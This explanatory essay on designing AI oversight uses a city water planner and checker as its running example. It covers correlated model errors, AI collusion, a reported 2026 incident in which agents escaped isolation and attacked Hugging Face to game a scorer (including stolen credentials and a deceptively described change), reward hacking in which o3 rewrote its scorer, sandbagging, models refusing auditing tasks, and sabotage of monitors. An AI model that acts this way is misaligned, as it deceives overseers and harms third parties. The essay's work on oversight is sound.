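Suppose the city replaces a checker that is 400 points behind the planner with one that is as capable as the planner. If each point of general ability adds a point of skill for both the planner and the checker, the chance of stopping a bad plan changes as follows.

| Checker's general ability | Task favours the planner by 400 points | Even task | Task favours the checker by 400 points |
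|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points behind the planner | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| Equal to the planner | 9% | 50% | 91% |

Upgrading to an equally capable checker multiplies the odds of stopping a bad plan by ten in every column, but that checker can still stop anywhere from 9 to 91 percent of bad plans. Checking tap pressure with a solver might belong in the right-hand column, while a forty-year forecast of river flow, based on measurements that only the planner collected, probably belongs on the left. Changing the task can help as much as changing the checker. If the city installed its own river gauges and this moved the forecast one column to the right, the old checker would do as well as an equally capable one would have done without the gauges.

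Even a 91 percent chance of catching a bad plan may be too low when mistakes are permanent. Engels and colleagues point out that the chance of keeping control shrinks each time people face the same risk. If a misaligned planner tried once a year to lock the city into a harmful scheme, and the checker stopped 91 percent of these attempts, the chance that at least one had succeeded would pass 50 percent in the eighth year. If the checker stopped only half of them, that chance would be 50 percent after the first attempt.

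The checker would have to be 1,600 points ahead of the planner at the task to miss only one bad plan in 10,000, which is comparable to the standard for reactors. If there is only a 1 percent chance that the planner is misaligned, a lead of only 800 points would keep the overall risk of a missed attempt to about one in 10,000. A checker equal to the planner in general ability could have that lead only on a task that strongly favours the checker.

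## Whether two AI systems fail together or work together

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the outage as evidence that severe harm doesn't require skill at deception. The outage also shows the weakness of a backup that shares a fault with the original. An office with a spare computer lost both machines if both had installed the update. The city's planner and checker could fail in the same way. If neither has learned that acidic water dissolves lead from old pipes, both will approve a plan that poisons the eastern districts, without either trying to deceive anyone.

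Two systems could also approve that plan because they were cooperating against the council. In both cases the council would receive a faulty plan with a clean report, but the remedies differ. A checker with different training might catch a fault that the planner missed, but different training may not help if the checker is protecting the planner, because it may already have detected the fault.

### What a shared blind spot costs

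Suppose the planner reviews its own drafts and misses 10 percent of serious faults, and the checker would also miss 10 percent. If their misses are independent, only 1 percent of faults get past both. Now suppose that some of each system's misses have a common cause, such as a gap in the manuals that both learned from. If *m* is the share of faults that each system misses and β is the share of those misses with a common cause, the share that gets past both is about

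β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)².

The first term covers faults that both systems miss for the same reason, and the second covers faults that both miss by coincidence. If *m* is 10 percent and β is 30 percent, the terms are 3 percent and about 0.5 percent, so about 3.5 percent of faults get past both systems. The checker is still worth having, because 10 percent would get through without it. But it cuts the number of missed faults to about a third, when it would have cut it to a tenth if the two systems' misses were independent.

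A third system with the same blind spot would lower the share of missed faults only from 3.5 percent to just over 3 percent, and no number of further systems could bring it below 3 percent. Replacing both systems with more capable ones might raise the share if the new ones were more alike. For example, two systems that each miss only 5 percent of faults would together miss 4 percent if 80 percent of each system's misses had a common cause.

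The city could estimate β by planting 200 known faults in old plans. If each system missed 20 of them, both would miss about two of the same faults if their failures were independent, and about seven if β were 30 percent. The estimate would cover only the kinds of fault the staff thought to plant, and the worst shared blind spots are probably for other kinds.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Disagreement between two systems gives the council some warning of a mistake, but they won't disagree if both make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options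 per question, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

Models from separate companies can still make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. On average, models from the same company made more similar mistakes, by about 2 percentage points on the Stanford leaderboard and about 7 on the other leaderboard, after allowing for accuracy.

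More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply by being right. They define similarity as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

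where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 90 percent of questions that have four options. If they were independent, they would agree about 81 percent of the time, almost always on the right answer. If they actually agree 90 percent of the time, κ is about 0.46. A value of 0 means that they are no more alike than independent models, and a value of 1 means that they always agree.

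Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its own group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty doesn't seem to account for much of this trend. Good models may get only the hardest questions wrong, and those questions may push every model towards the same tempting answer, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different internal design did not clearly reduce it.

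These models date from early 2025 or before and were answering multiple-choice questions, which is very different from reviewing a water network. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a follow-up study, also found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models shared wrong answers and were often confident in them. All four models tested gave wrong answers to the same six of 46 science questions. The sample was small and exploratory, and the main comparison between the companies was not statistically significant. Some of the shared errors may also have come from faulty questions.

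*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts more carefully for tempting wrong answers by comparing the overlap between two models with the overlap expected from other models' wrong answers to the same question. It reports that inferred differences in how models generate their answers predict how often they fail together. If this holds for engineering work, such a measure would be a better way for a city to choose a checker than the company's name.

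### Votes and objections

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote among models. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. By comparison, a majority vote of 15 independent voters, each right 75 percent of the time, would be right about 98 percent of the time.

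At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a council that decided by vote would often reject the right answer. It could use that answer if it investigated every objection, had time for the false alarms, and had engineers who could tell which objection was sound. This favours Drexler's arrangement, in which any single checker can send a plan back, over one in which the checkers vote.

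Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation of hiring. Each employer used an AI model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a model picked at random from those available, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the models' agreement was not necessarily all error. Still, an applicant whom one model underrated had far fewer second chances than you would expect with 20 employers.

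Differences between models can also be useful. When Goel and colleagues used smaller models to train larger ones, a method called weak-to-strong generalisation, the larger models improved most where the two had made different mistakes. The larger models trained this way also correctly answered 42 percent of the questions that their smaller supervisors got right but that a larger model trained on the correct answers got wrong. This fits Mahran's argument that a weaker checker can still add something.

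### Judges that favour their own kind

A checker has to judge the planner's work, and AI judges tend to be generous to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like its own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. In one case, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as right, compared with 67 percent for a large Llama model from Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

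A judge can favor another model's wrong answers without anything like loyalty, because it will mark a wrong answer as right if its own answer is the same. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models for this reason, especially models from the same company as the judge. They underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge whose own answer is wrong can't give credit for the right one. If the city's checker is less able than its planner, the council can expect it to miss the errors they share and to object to some of the planner's best work.

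More recent models have the problem too. When Hong tested six of them on Epoch AI's own work in November 2026, they preferred their own output to better work by people. A checker with that bias might approve a plan written in its own style and object to the city engineers' improvements.

Systems that monitor AI can be built with shared faults. The external review of DeepMind's safety case says that AI systems are more prone than human employees to common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many parts fail at once. It also found that DeepMind's tests for stealth were less independent of one another than their number suggested. The review warns that AI could deliberately sabotage the monitors and tests it helps to write. A misaligned model could slightly weaken a test, reviewers could approve the change because they trust code written by AI, and months later a more capable successor would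 be evaluated with the weakened test.

An honest model could have much the same effect by accident. If it fails to recognise that a kind of behaviour is dangerous, it won't write a monitor to detect that behaviour, and its successor may fail to recognise the danger too. The city would run this risk if it asked the planner to write the software that checks the planner's work.

### Would superintelligent systems take each other's side?

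Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, asked on Twitter for the strongest arguments against a balance of power among AI systems that would let people keep enforcing the law. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligent systems would form a natural coalition without people, so the balance of power would be only among the AI systems. He said they could make "logical handshakes", roughly deals that each side can trust because it can work out how the other will decide. They could also jointly build a new system that they all trusted.

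People usually need courts, reputations or repeated dealings to make a promise credible. Drexler recommends keeping encounters between AI systems short and separate, but this would give less protection if two systems could verify each other's promises directly.

D'Angelo answered that prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with one another far more often than with any one citizen, yet they don't unite against the people they represent, and the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers couldn't easily wipe out everyone else. D'Angelo said they wouldn't want to even if they could, since it would leave them worse off and go against their values. Yudkowsky agreed that many lawyers would feel that way, but said building even one AI system with such values is the alignment problem. Without such a system, the coalition would have no reason to protect people.

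The comparison with lawyers shows that a common language and frequent contact aren't enough to produce a conspiracy. The conspirators must also want something they can get only by cooperating, and have a fair chance of getting away with it. Lawyers meet neither condition, since they live in the same society as their clients and don't control the police. It's much less clear that two misaligned AI systems would fail to meet these conditions, particularly if they also ran a city's water, payments and alarms.

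Drexler had a similar argument with critics of his proposal. One asked him to imagine 20 systems much cleverer than he is, all of which would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. The critic thought it hubris to expect that he could get them to choose the result that was worse for them. Drexler replied that dismissing a whole family of safety methods requires something close to a theorem, not general remarks about clever entities. He cited Paul Christiano, who had written in 2015 that the case for inevitable collusion rests on many unstated assumptions.

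One of those assumptions is that every system has a goal beyond its job. A checker that cares only about finding faults has nothing to gain from a joint plot, however clever it is. If training has given it a lasting goal of its own, the critic's argument becomes much stronger. Drexler thinks collusion would be hard even then. A superintelligent checker might infer that other such systems exist, but it would also infer that some have different aims and are rewarded for exposing it, so it would conclude that plotting was risky.

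Copies of the same system are a harder case, since one may have no reason to betray another. Drexler suggests that auditors save a copy's state and rerun it from that point many times under different circumstances. The copy would have to keep up any deception in every trial without remembering the others.

AI systems with rival owners may still cooperate with each other. Writing on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra considers a future in which the American and Chinese militaries both depend on AI. Developers would probably train the two countries' systems in broadly similar ways. If both turned out severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. Similarly, if a city bought its AI planner and AI checker from fierce competitors, the two systems could cooperate against the city, because their goals might have nothing to do with the money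 the companies were competing for.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents cooperated without authorisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to leave messages where others could read them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

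Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they used the board to look for a way to fool the program that scored them. They thought data held by Hugging Face might reveal how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, and some of the recipients passed parts of their work to others. Agents that were running out of their computing budget sometimes handed their notes to a successor. The group also developed rules for pausing work and vetoing proposals. METR judged that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

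Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the rest. Many of these volunteers believed that they had already failed, so their behavior is weaker evidence of a tendency to help other AI systems than it may appear. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent proposed a risky experiment but cancelled its own part after estimating that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, an AI classifier found an interest in the scoring program in 97 and a wish to help other agents or the group in 21.

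A city that relies on an AI checker needs to know whether AI systems will report one another. Agents in the incident often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical. Yet a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person or reporting the behaviour outside the group, and none did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board instead.

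Agents sometimes restrained one another. One asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first accepted the veto. Another agent decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. The agents could recognise misconduct and sometimes act on it, but they treated the group as the authority to consult.

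#### How far this applies to a planner and a checker

The incident is good evidence that declaring AI systems separate doesn't keep them separate, and that similar agents can cooperate on a large scale without instructions from people. It is much weaker evidence about how rival systems would behave. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told the agents to watch each other or rewarded them for exposing cheating. Each was working toward a passing score, and one agent's success did not reduce another's chances. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain part of what happened.

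The transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so they can't show how many of the tens of thousands of agents would have joined if they had found it. METR also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and warned that its findings probably contain errors.

The agents' similarity may also have helped them communicate. Many of their messages were so terse that the investigators expected other agents to need more context, but those agents often seemed to understand them at once. METR suggests that copies of the same model, working on similar tasks, may already have shared the missing context. If so, a planner and checker built on one model might need very little communication to coordinate, and a person reading their messages might not notice.

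### Detecting collusion from the inside

Researchers at Oxford have tried to detect collusion without relying on what AI agents say. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes how they trained *probes*, simple programs that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, to find signs that an agent is colluding. They then combined the results for the whole group, for example by checking whether a few agents' results differed from the rest.

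The researchers tried this on blackjack, with one agent counting cards and using ordinary table talk to tell a teammate when to raise its bets. The two agents invent a new code before each game. In each of four model families, the best method separated colluding games from honest ones almost perfectly, though the researchers had trained the probes on a different kind of task. An AI monitor that read only the conversation could not tell the games apart. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, to look for suspicious behaviour, it marked every game as collusion.

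The probes were less reliable in the other scenarios, which included committee votes, sabotaged code reviews and stock market manipulation. Even a small error rate could be a problem if collusion is rare. If one review in 1,000 involves collusion, and a probe catches 95 percent of those cases but also flags 1 percent of honest reviews, only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real. The council would need another way to investigate each alarm, such as having engineers recheck the plan.

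The method also needs access to the models' internal activity. Developers have this for their own models, and so does anyone who runs models whose weights are public. A city that bought its planner from one company and its checker from another would usually not have access to either model's internal activity, and the two companies would have to share data about their models' internals to combine the results. A city that got both systems from one developer would avoid this problem, but the systems would probably be more alike. A city could get both access and variety by running two quite different models with public weights, if it could find models capable enough for the work.

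### Which safeguards against collusion exist today

The July agents met almost none of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion. There were many of them, but nearly all came from one model, so for this purpose they were close to a single actor. A fraction of them was enough to carry out the attack. A single report to a person might have stopped it, but the agents had no obvious way to report it and no reward for doing so. The limits on communication also failed, because many agents ran for days and could read what the others had done. They had also studied a published paper about the test they were taking.

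A city could do better than this. Besides limiting each checker's memory and contact with the planner, it could watch for attempts to get around those limits, give every checker a direct way to reach the city's engineers, and reward warnings that turn out to be right. It would be hard, though, to limit the memory of a checker that has to follow the executor's work hour by hour.

Variety is harder to get, because it depends on what developers offer for sale. Cotra points out that if AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large one in capability, and everyone might have to rely on one company's AI for protection against that same AI. The only checker as capable as the city's planner would then be a closely related AI. Governments could try to keep several companies at a similar level, but she warns that a closer race would leave each company less time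 to make its systems safe.

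## What people can still do when a checker raises the alarm

Suppose the checker reports that the executor has recorded pressure tests on forty new mains, but no crew carried them out. The city's engineers have to find out whether this is true, and somebody has to keep the mains shut until they know. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that they should and have enough control to do it. They also count time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight. The council must also be able to afford idle crews during the stoppage.

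Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to prevent it. The city's duty officer would be in that position if he were responsible for the water but couldn't interpret the test records or order a valve closed.

### How METR read the Hugging Face transcripts

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to establish what AI agents did. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They couldn't read all this themselves, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000,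 for free.

METR gives reasons to doubt what its AI readers reported. The readers made mistakes, and the investigators took a long time to notice some of them. One reader left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

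The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved it. A council that asked a second AI to review its checker's findings could be wrongly reassured in the same way.

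Finally, the readers might have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and reading the transcripts might have made cooperation with other agents more salient to it. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught any. They thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the readers' errors, but that they couldn't have done a similar investigation without AI in the time they had.

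The investigators used smaller checks to judge how far they could rely on the evidence. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this, they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. They also found that agents had faked some of the recorded actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a skilful enough fake might have left no trace.

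According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full outside investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months. Investigators would have to establish whether particular training had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work. The city can act to protect its residents sooner. A crew can retest a few of the forty mains the next morning, and the council can keep all of them closed while someone works out why the records were false.

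### How many alarms are real

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well AI systems find misbehaviour in such transcripts. They used records of AI agents working on METR's test tasks. Human reviewers had already labelled these records, so Hall and Thompson could compare the auditors' verdicts with the reviewers'. The auditors were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested in 2025, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Hall and Thompson also added transcripts in which agents had done risky things while working for ordinary users.

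In METR's transcripts, the auditors looked for *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and *sandbagging*, in which it hides what it can do. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had changed the function that scored its work so that any answer would pass, and had written in its reasoning that the scorer would now treat every submission as correct.

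Auditors may do worse against newer models, which can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The sandbagging was also mostly artificial, since researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then removed those instructions from its written reasoning. A model that hid its abilities for its own reasons might leave different clues.

Two other models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to act as auditors. Hall and Thompson suspected that different instructions would have persuaded the models, but kept METR's wording so they could compare the results. METR's investigators had a similar problem until OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters against hacking. A city should find out before an emergency whether its checker will examine evidence of wrongdoing.

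Trying to catch every real problem produced more false alarms. Hall and Thompson concluded that the auditors they tested were extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that using them to catch nearly every case was not feasible.

As with the Oxford probes for collusion, most alarms will be false if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the city's AI systems complete 100,000 runs a year, each a separate job such as ordering pipe or redirecting water around a repair, and 0.1 percent of them, or 100 runs, go badly wrong. A checker that catches 98 percent of bad runs and wrongly flags 2 percent of good ones would flag 98 bad runs and 1,998 good ones, so only about 5 percent of its 2,096 alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of good runs, as in Hall and Thompson's comparison, about 2 percent of its roughly 5,100 alarms would be real.

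One engineer would need about 13 working weeks to review 2,096 alarms at fifteen minutes each. Because 95 percent of them would be false, she could easily get into the habit of dismissing alarms without reading them. For half the alarms to be real, the checker could wrongly flag only about 0.1 percent of good runs.

The city could have another checker reread the flagged runs. If it had the same error rates as the first checker and made its mistakes independently of it, about 136 alarms would remain, and 71 percent of them would be real. But if half of the original false alarms came from something that misled both checkers, about 1,100 would remain, and 9 percent would be real.

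Estimating how common bad runs are is easier, because nobody has to know which alarms are real. The estimate is

(share of runs flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this is (2.096 − 2) / (98 − 2), or 0.1 percent. But when bad runs are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimate. If the engineers thought the rate was 2.1 percent instead of 2, they would conclude there were no bad runs. If 10 percent of runs were bad, the same mistake would lower their estimate only to 9.9 percent. The council could therefore use the method to learn whether its systems often cut corners, but not whether one of them had done something disastrous.

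People can also concentrate on the most suspicious cases. In a test described on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic had an automated auditor and a human auditor look for three saboteur models. The automated auditor on its own identified only one. The human auditor found the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour. Three models are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the test shows that people can use a checker's results to find evidence that the checker itself fails to interpret correctly.

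#### When an alarm is worth acting on

The council doesn't have to be sure that an alarm is real before acting on it. If *p* is the probability that it is real, *L* the loss that stopping would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping, then stopping is worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *p* is about 5 percent, the loss must be more than about 21 times the cost. Keeping one main closed overnight might cost $5,000, so the city should do it to avoid a 5 percent chance of a $1 million contamination. Stopping the whole rebuilding for a month might cost $10 million, which the same evidence would justify only if stopping prevented a loss of more than about $210 million.

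The city can make stopping less disruptive before any alarm sounds. For example, if it connects two districts so that either can supply the other, the engineers can close a main on weaker evidence. A checker that could only recommend halting the whole project would be much less useful, because the council would reasonably ignore most of its warnings.

### Why the human part weakens

A council that handles its first few alarms well may handle later ones worse, even if the checker is just as good. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in AI research, where AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. They define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. A company with excellent reviewers may still have a gap if it skips reviews to save time or money.

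Automation can narrow the gap between the review that is needed and the review people can do. AI systems can take over routine work, giving people more time for review, and they leave detailed records. Managers can also monitor them continuously, which human employees would find unacceptable, and more capable systems may make fewer errors. But automation can also produce more work to review, results that are harder to understand and decisions with higher stakes, while companies employ fewer people who could check them. Suppose a water department needs 1,000 hours of review a month and manages 900. If AI triples the work that needs review but only doubles the amount the department can review, the gap grows from 100 hours to 1,200.

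Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how their researchers spend their time, which high-stakes decisions they leave to AI, and what their AI systems are allowed to do. They also suggest looking back to see how well oversight worked, which the city could do by having an outside engineer re-examine fifty approved design changes each year and count the errors the first review missed.

#### Skill that people no longer use

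The engineers also need practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI can weaken oversight, because overseers lose the skill they need to notice mistakes. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. It also cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that an automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts, about 55 percent of the time, although they had the information to catch the fault.

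The article is a commentary, and the simulator studies show that people trust automation too readily, not that they lose skills. Still, the article's remedy is sensible. Pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, and the World Economic Forum wants other professionals to practise regularly without AI too. It also says oversight rules should require people to demonstrate that they can override the system. The city's engineers might run one district by hand for a week every three months. They might run it less well than the AI, and residents would then face more leaks or higher electricity costs. Practice on ordinary days also wouldn't teach the engineers to recognise a fault that only the planner understands, but the council would learn from it whether it could switch off the executor.

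#### Competition that rewards delegation

An organisation can also come under pressure to reduce human review because it may lose business to competitors that delegate more to AI. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems that act for themselves will tend to displace those that only advise. Having people approve each step slows a system down, and a system that can choose its own actions can learn more effectively.

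Competition can also discourage companies from delegating to AI, since a company whose agents keep deleting customers' data will lose those customers. But this works only if customers notice the harm and can trace it to the company. A city water department faces less of this pressure than a trading firm, because residents can't switch to another water supply. Its contractors do compete, though, and one whose AI never waits for human approval may be able to offer the lowest price.

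*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole societies. It argues that economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. As AI replaces human labour, this need weakens, and institutions may serve people less well even if no AI system plots against anyone. In the city, engineers can stop an unsafe reservoir today by refusing to build it. If the executor could build it without them, they could still object, but their refusal would no longer stop the project.

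Residents could still vote out the council, and voting rights don't depend on anyone's labour. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would also shape the culture and politics in which people use those rights. This is a plausible account of how people could lose control, but most of it concerns the future, and people who see it happening may be able to change course.

### Asking people for approval

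John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI (not the Carl Shulman who defended competition between AI systems), proposed one way to resist this pressure in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Developers would build capable AI systems to ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing an employee. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its pros and cons before approving it, so the AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them.

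Before filling a reservoir, for example, the executor might explain the flood maps to the councillors and ask which streets would flood if the dam failed. If they couldn't answer, it would have to explain again or wait. Schulman thinks developers could start on this now, because it would be hard but possible with current methods and would already help with security. An assistant that asks before handing over a password can protect its user from a fraudulent website.

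Schulman called his own idea deeply flawed. Approval takes time, so organisations would be under heavy pressure to drop it. He was more worried that regulators would come under pressure to protect jobs by stopping AI from doing things it ought to be able to do. He said New York's subway trains, for example, still have conductors because their union lobbied for them.

The proposal has two further weaknesses when people don't know whether the AI is trustworthy. The AI enforces the rule itself, so if it is misaligned, it could treat an important action as minor. It also writes the lesson, so councillors could pass a quiz on a misleading account of the plan. The city could reduce both risks by listing in advance the actions that need approval and having the checker or an engineer write the quiz.

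Even then, the councillors' time would limit how many decisions they could make. If they have 20 hours a month for this work and a properly explained decision takes two hours, they can make ten a month. They might decide on the reservoir, the tariff and the order in which districts get new pipes, and leave the choice of pumps to the executor.

### Permissions and steps that people can reverse

People can set limits in advance on actions that nobody approves individually. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a legal and technical system for doing this. A register would tie each AI agent to an identified person or organisation. Digital legal instruments would set out what the agent may do, software would check its actions against them as it worked, and people could revoke its authority. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made harm from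 such agents foreseeable, so a responsible director or official could not authorise one without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority.

The city might let its purchasing agent spend up to $50,000 per order, in two named districts, until 30 June. The expiry date would be especially useful because the agent would have to stop unless somebody renewed its permission. Without one, the agent would carry on until somebody noticed a problem and had the confidence to intervene.

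Someone still has to write good rules. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants who stay outside the system among its limits, and they leave practical testing to later work. As with Scientist AI's guardrail, the city would also need a limit on the total, or the agent could place a hundred $50,000 orders for the wrong pipe. Revoking the agent's authority would stop the next order but wouldn't remove pipe that crews had already laid.

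The council can limit that damage by doing the work in steps it can undo. For example, it could keep the old treatment works running beside the new one for a year. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the new works has a fault that would cost the city $400 million, and that running both for a year would prevent the loss in four cases out of five. Running both would then save $16 million on average, so it would be worth doing if it cost less than that.

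Some steps can't be tried out first, such as flooding a valley. A fallback can also disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. The city's old treatment works will be of little use in an emergency if everyone who knew how to run it has retired.

### Outside evaluators and the power to block training

None of these measures lets a city influence how developers train its planner. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants governments to have some of that influence. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to pace development at the frontier.

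Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes a proposal under which companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

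A legal right of access would fix a weakness in the Hugging Face investigation. METR's investigators were at OpenAI by invitation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. But the investigators also wrote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings. Evaluators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

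Access alone doesn't put anything right. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, points out that audits only produce information, which other people then have to understand and use. Auditors may also struggle to keep up, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

A government with the power to block training could act on what the evaluators found, but officials would often have to act on uncertain evidence. Lifland thinks the state of risk assessment makes disputed judgments unavoidable. He still supports the power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest. To slow AI research, he would rather limit the computing power companies can use for it than wait for a model to reach a dangerous level of ability.

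#### What a delay costs and what it buys

Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment training. It also plans to wait 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model to improve later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

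Lifland estimates from his model of AI progress that the six-week delay set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. He also estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These are middle estimates from a very uncertain forecast, and they leave out any benefit from the better security and alignment work that Anthropic did in the meantime.

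Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and that the United States would lose its lead over China long before then if it slowed down alone.

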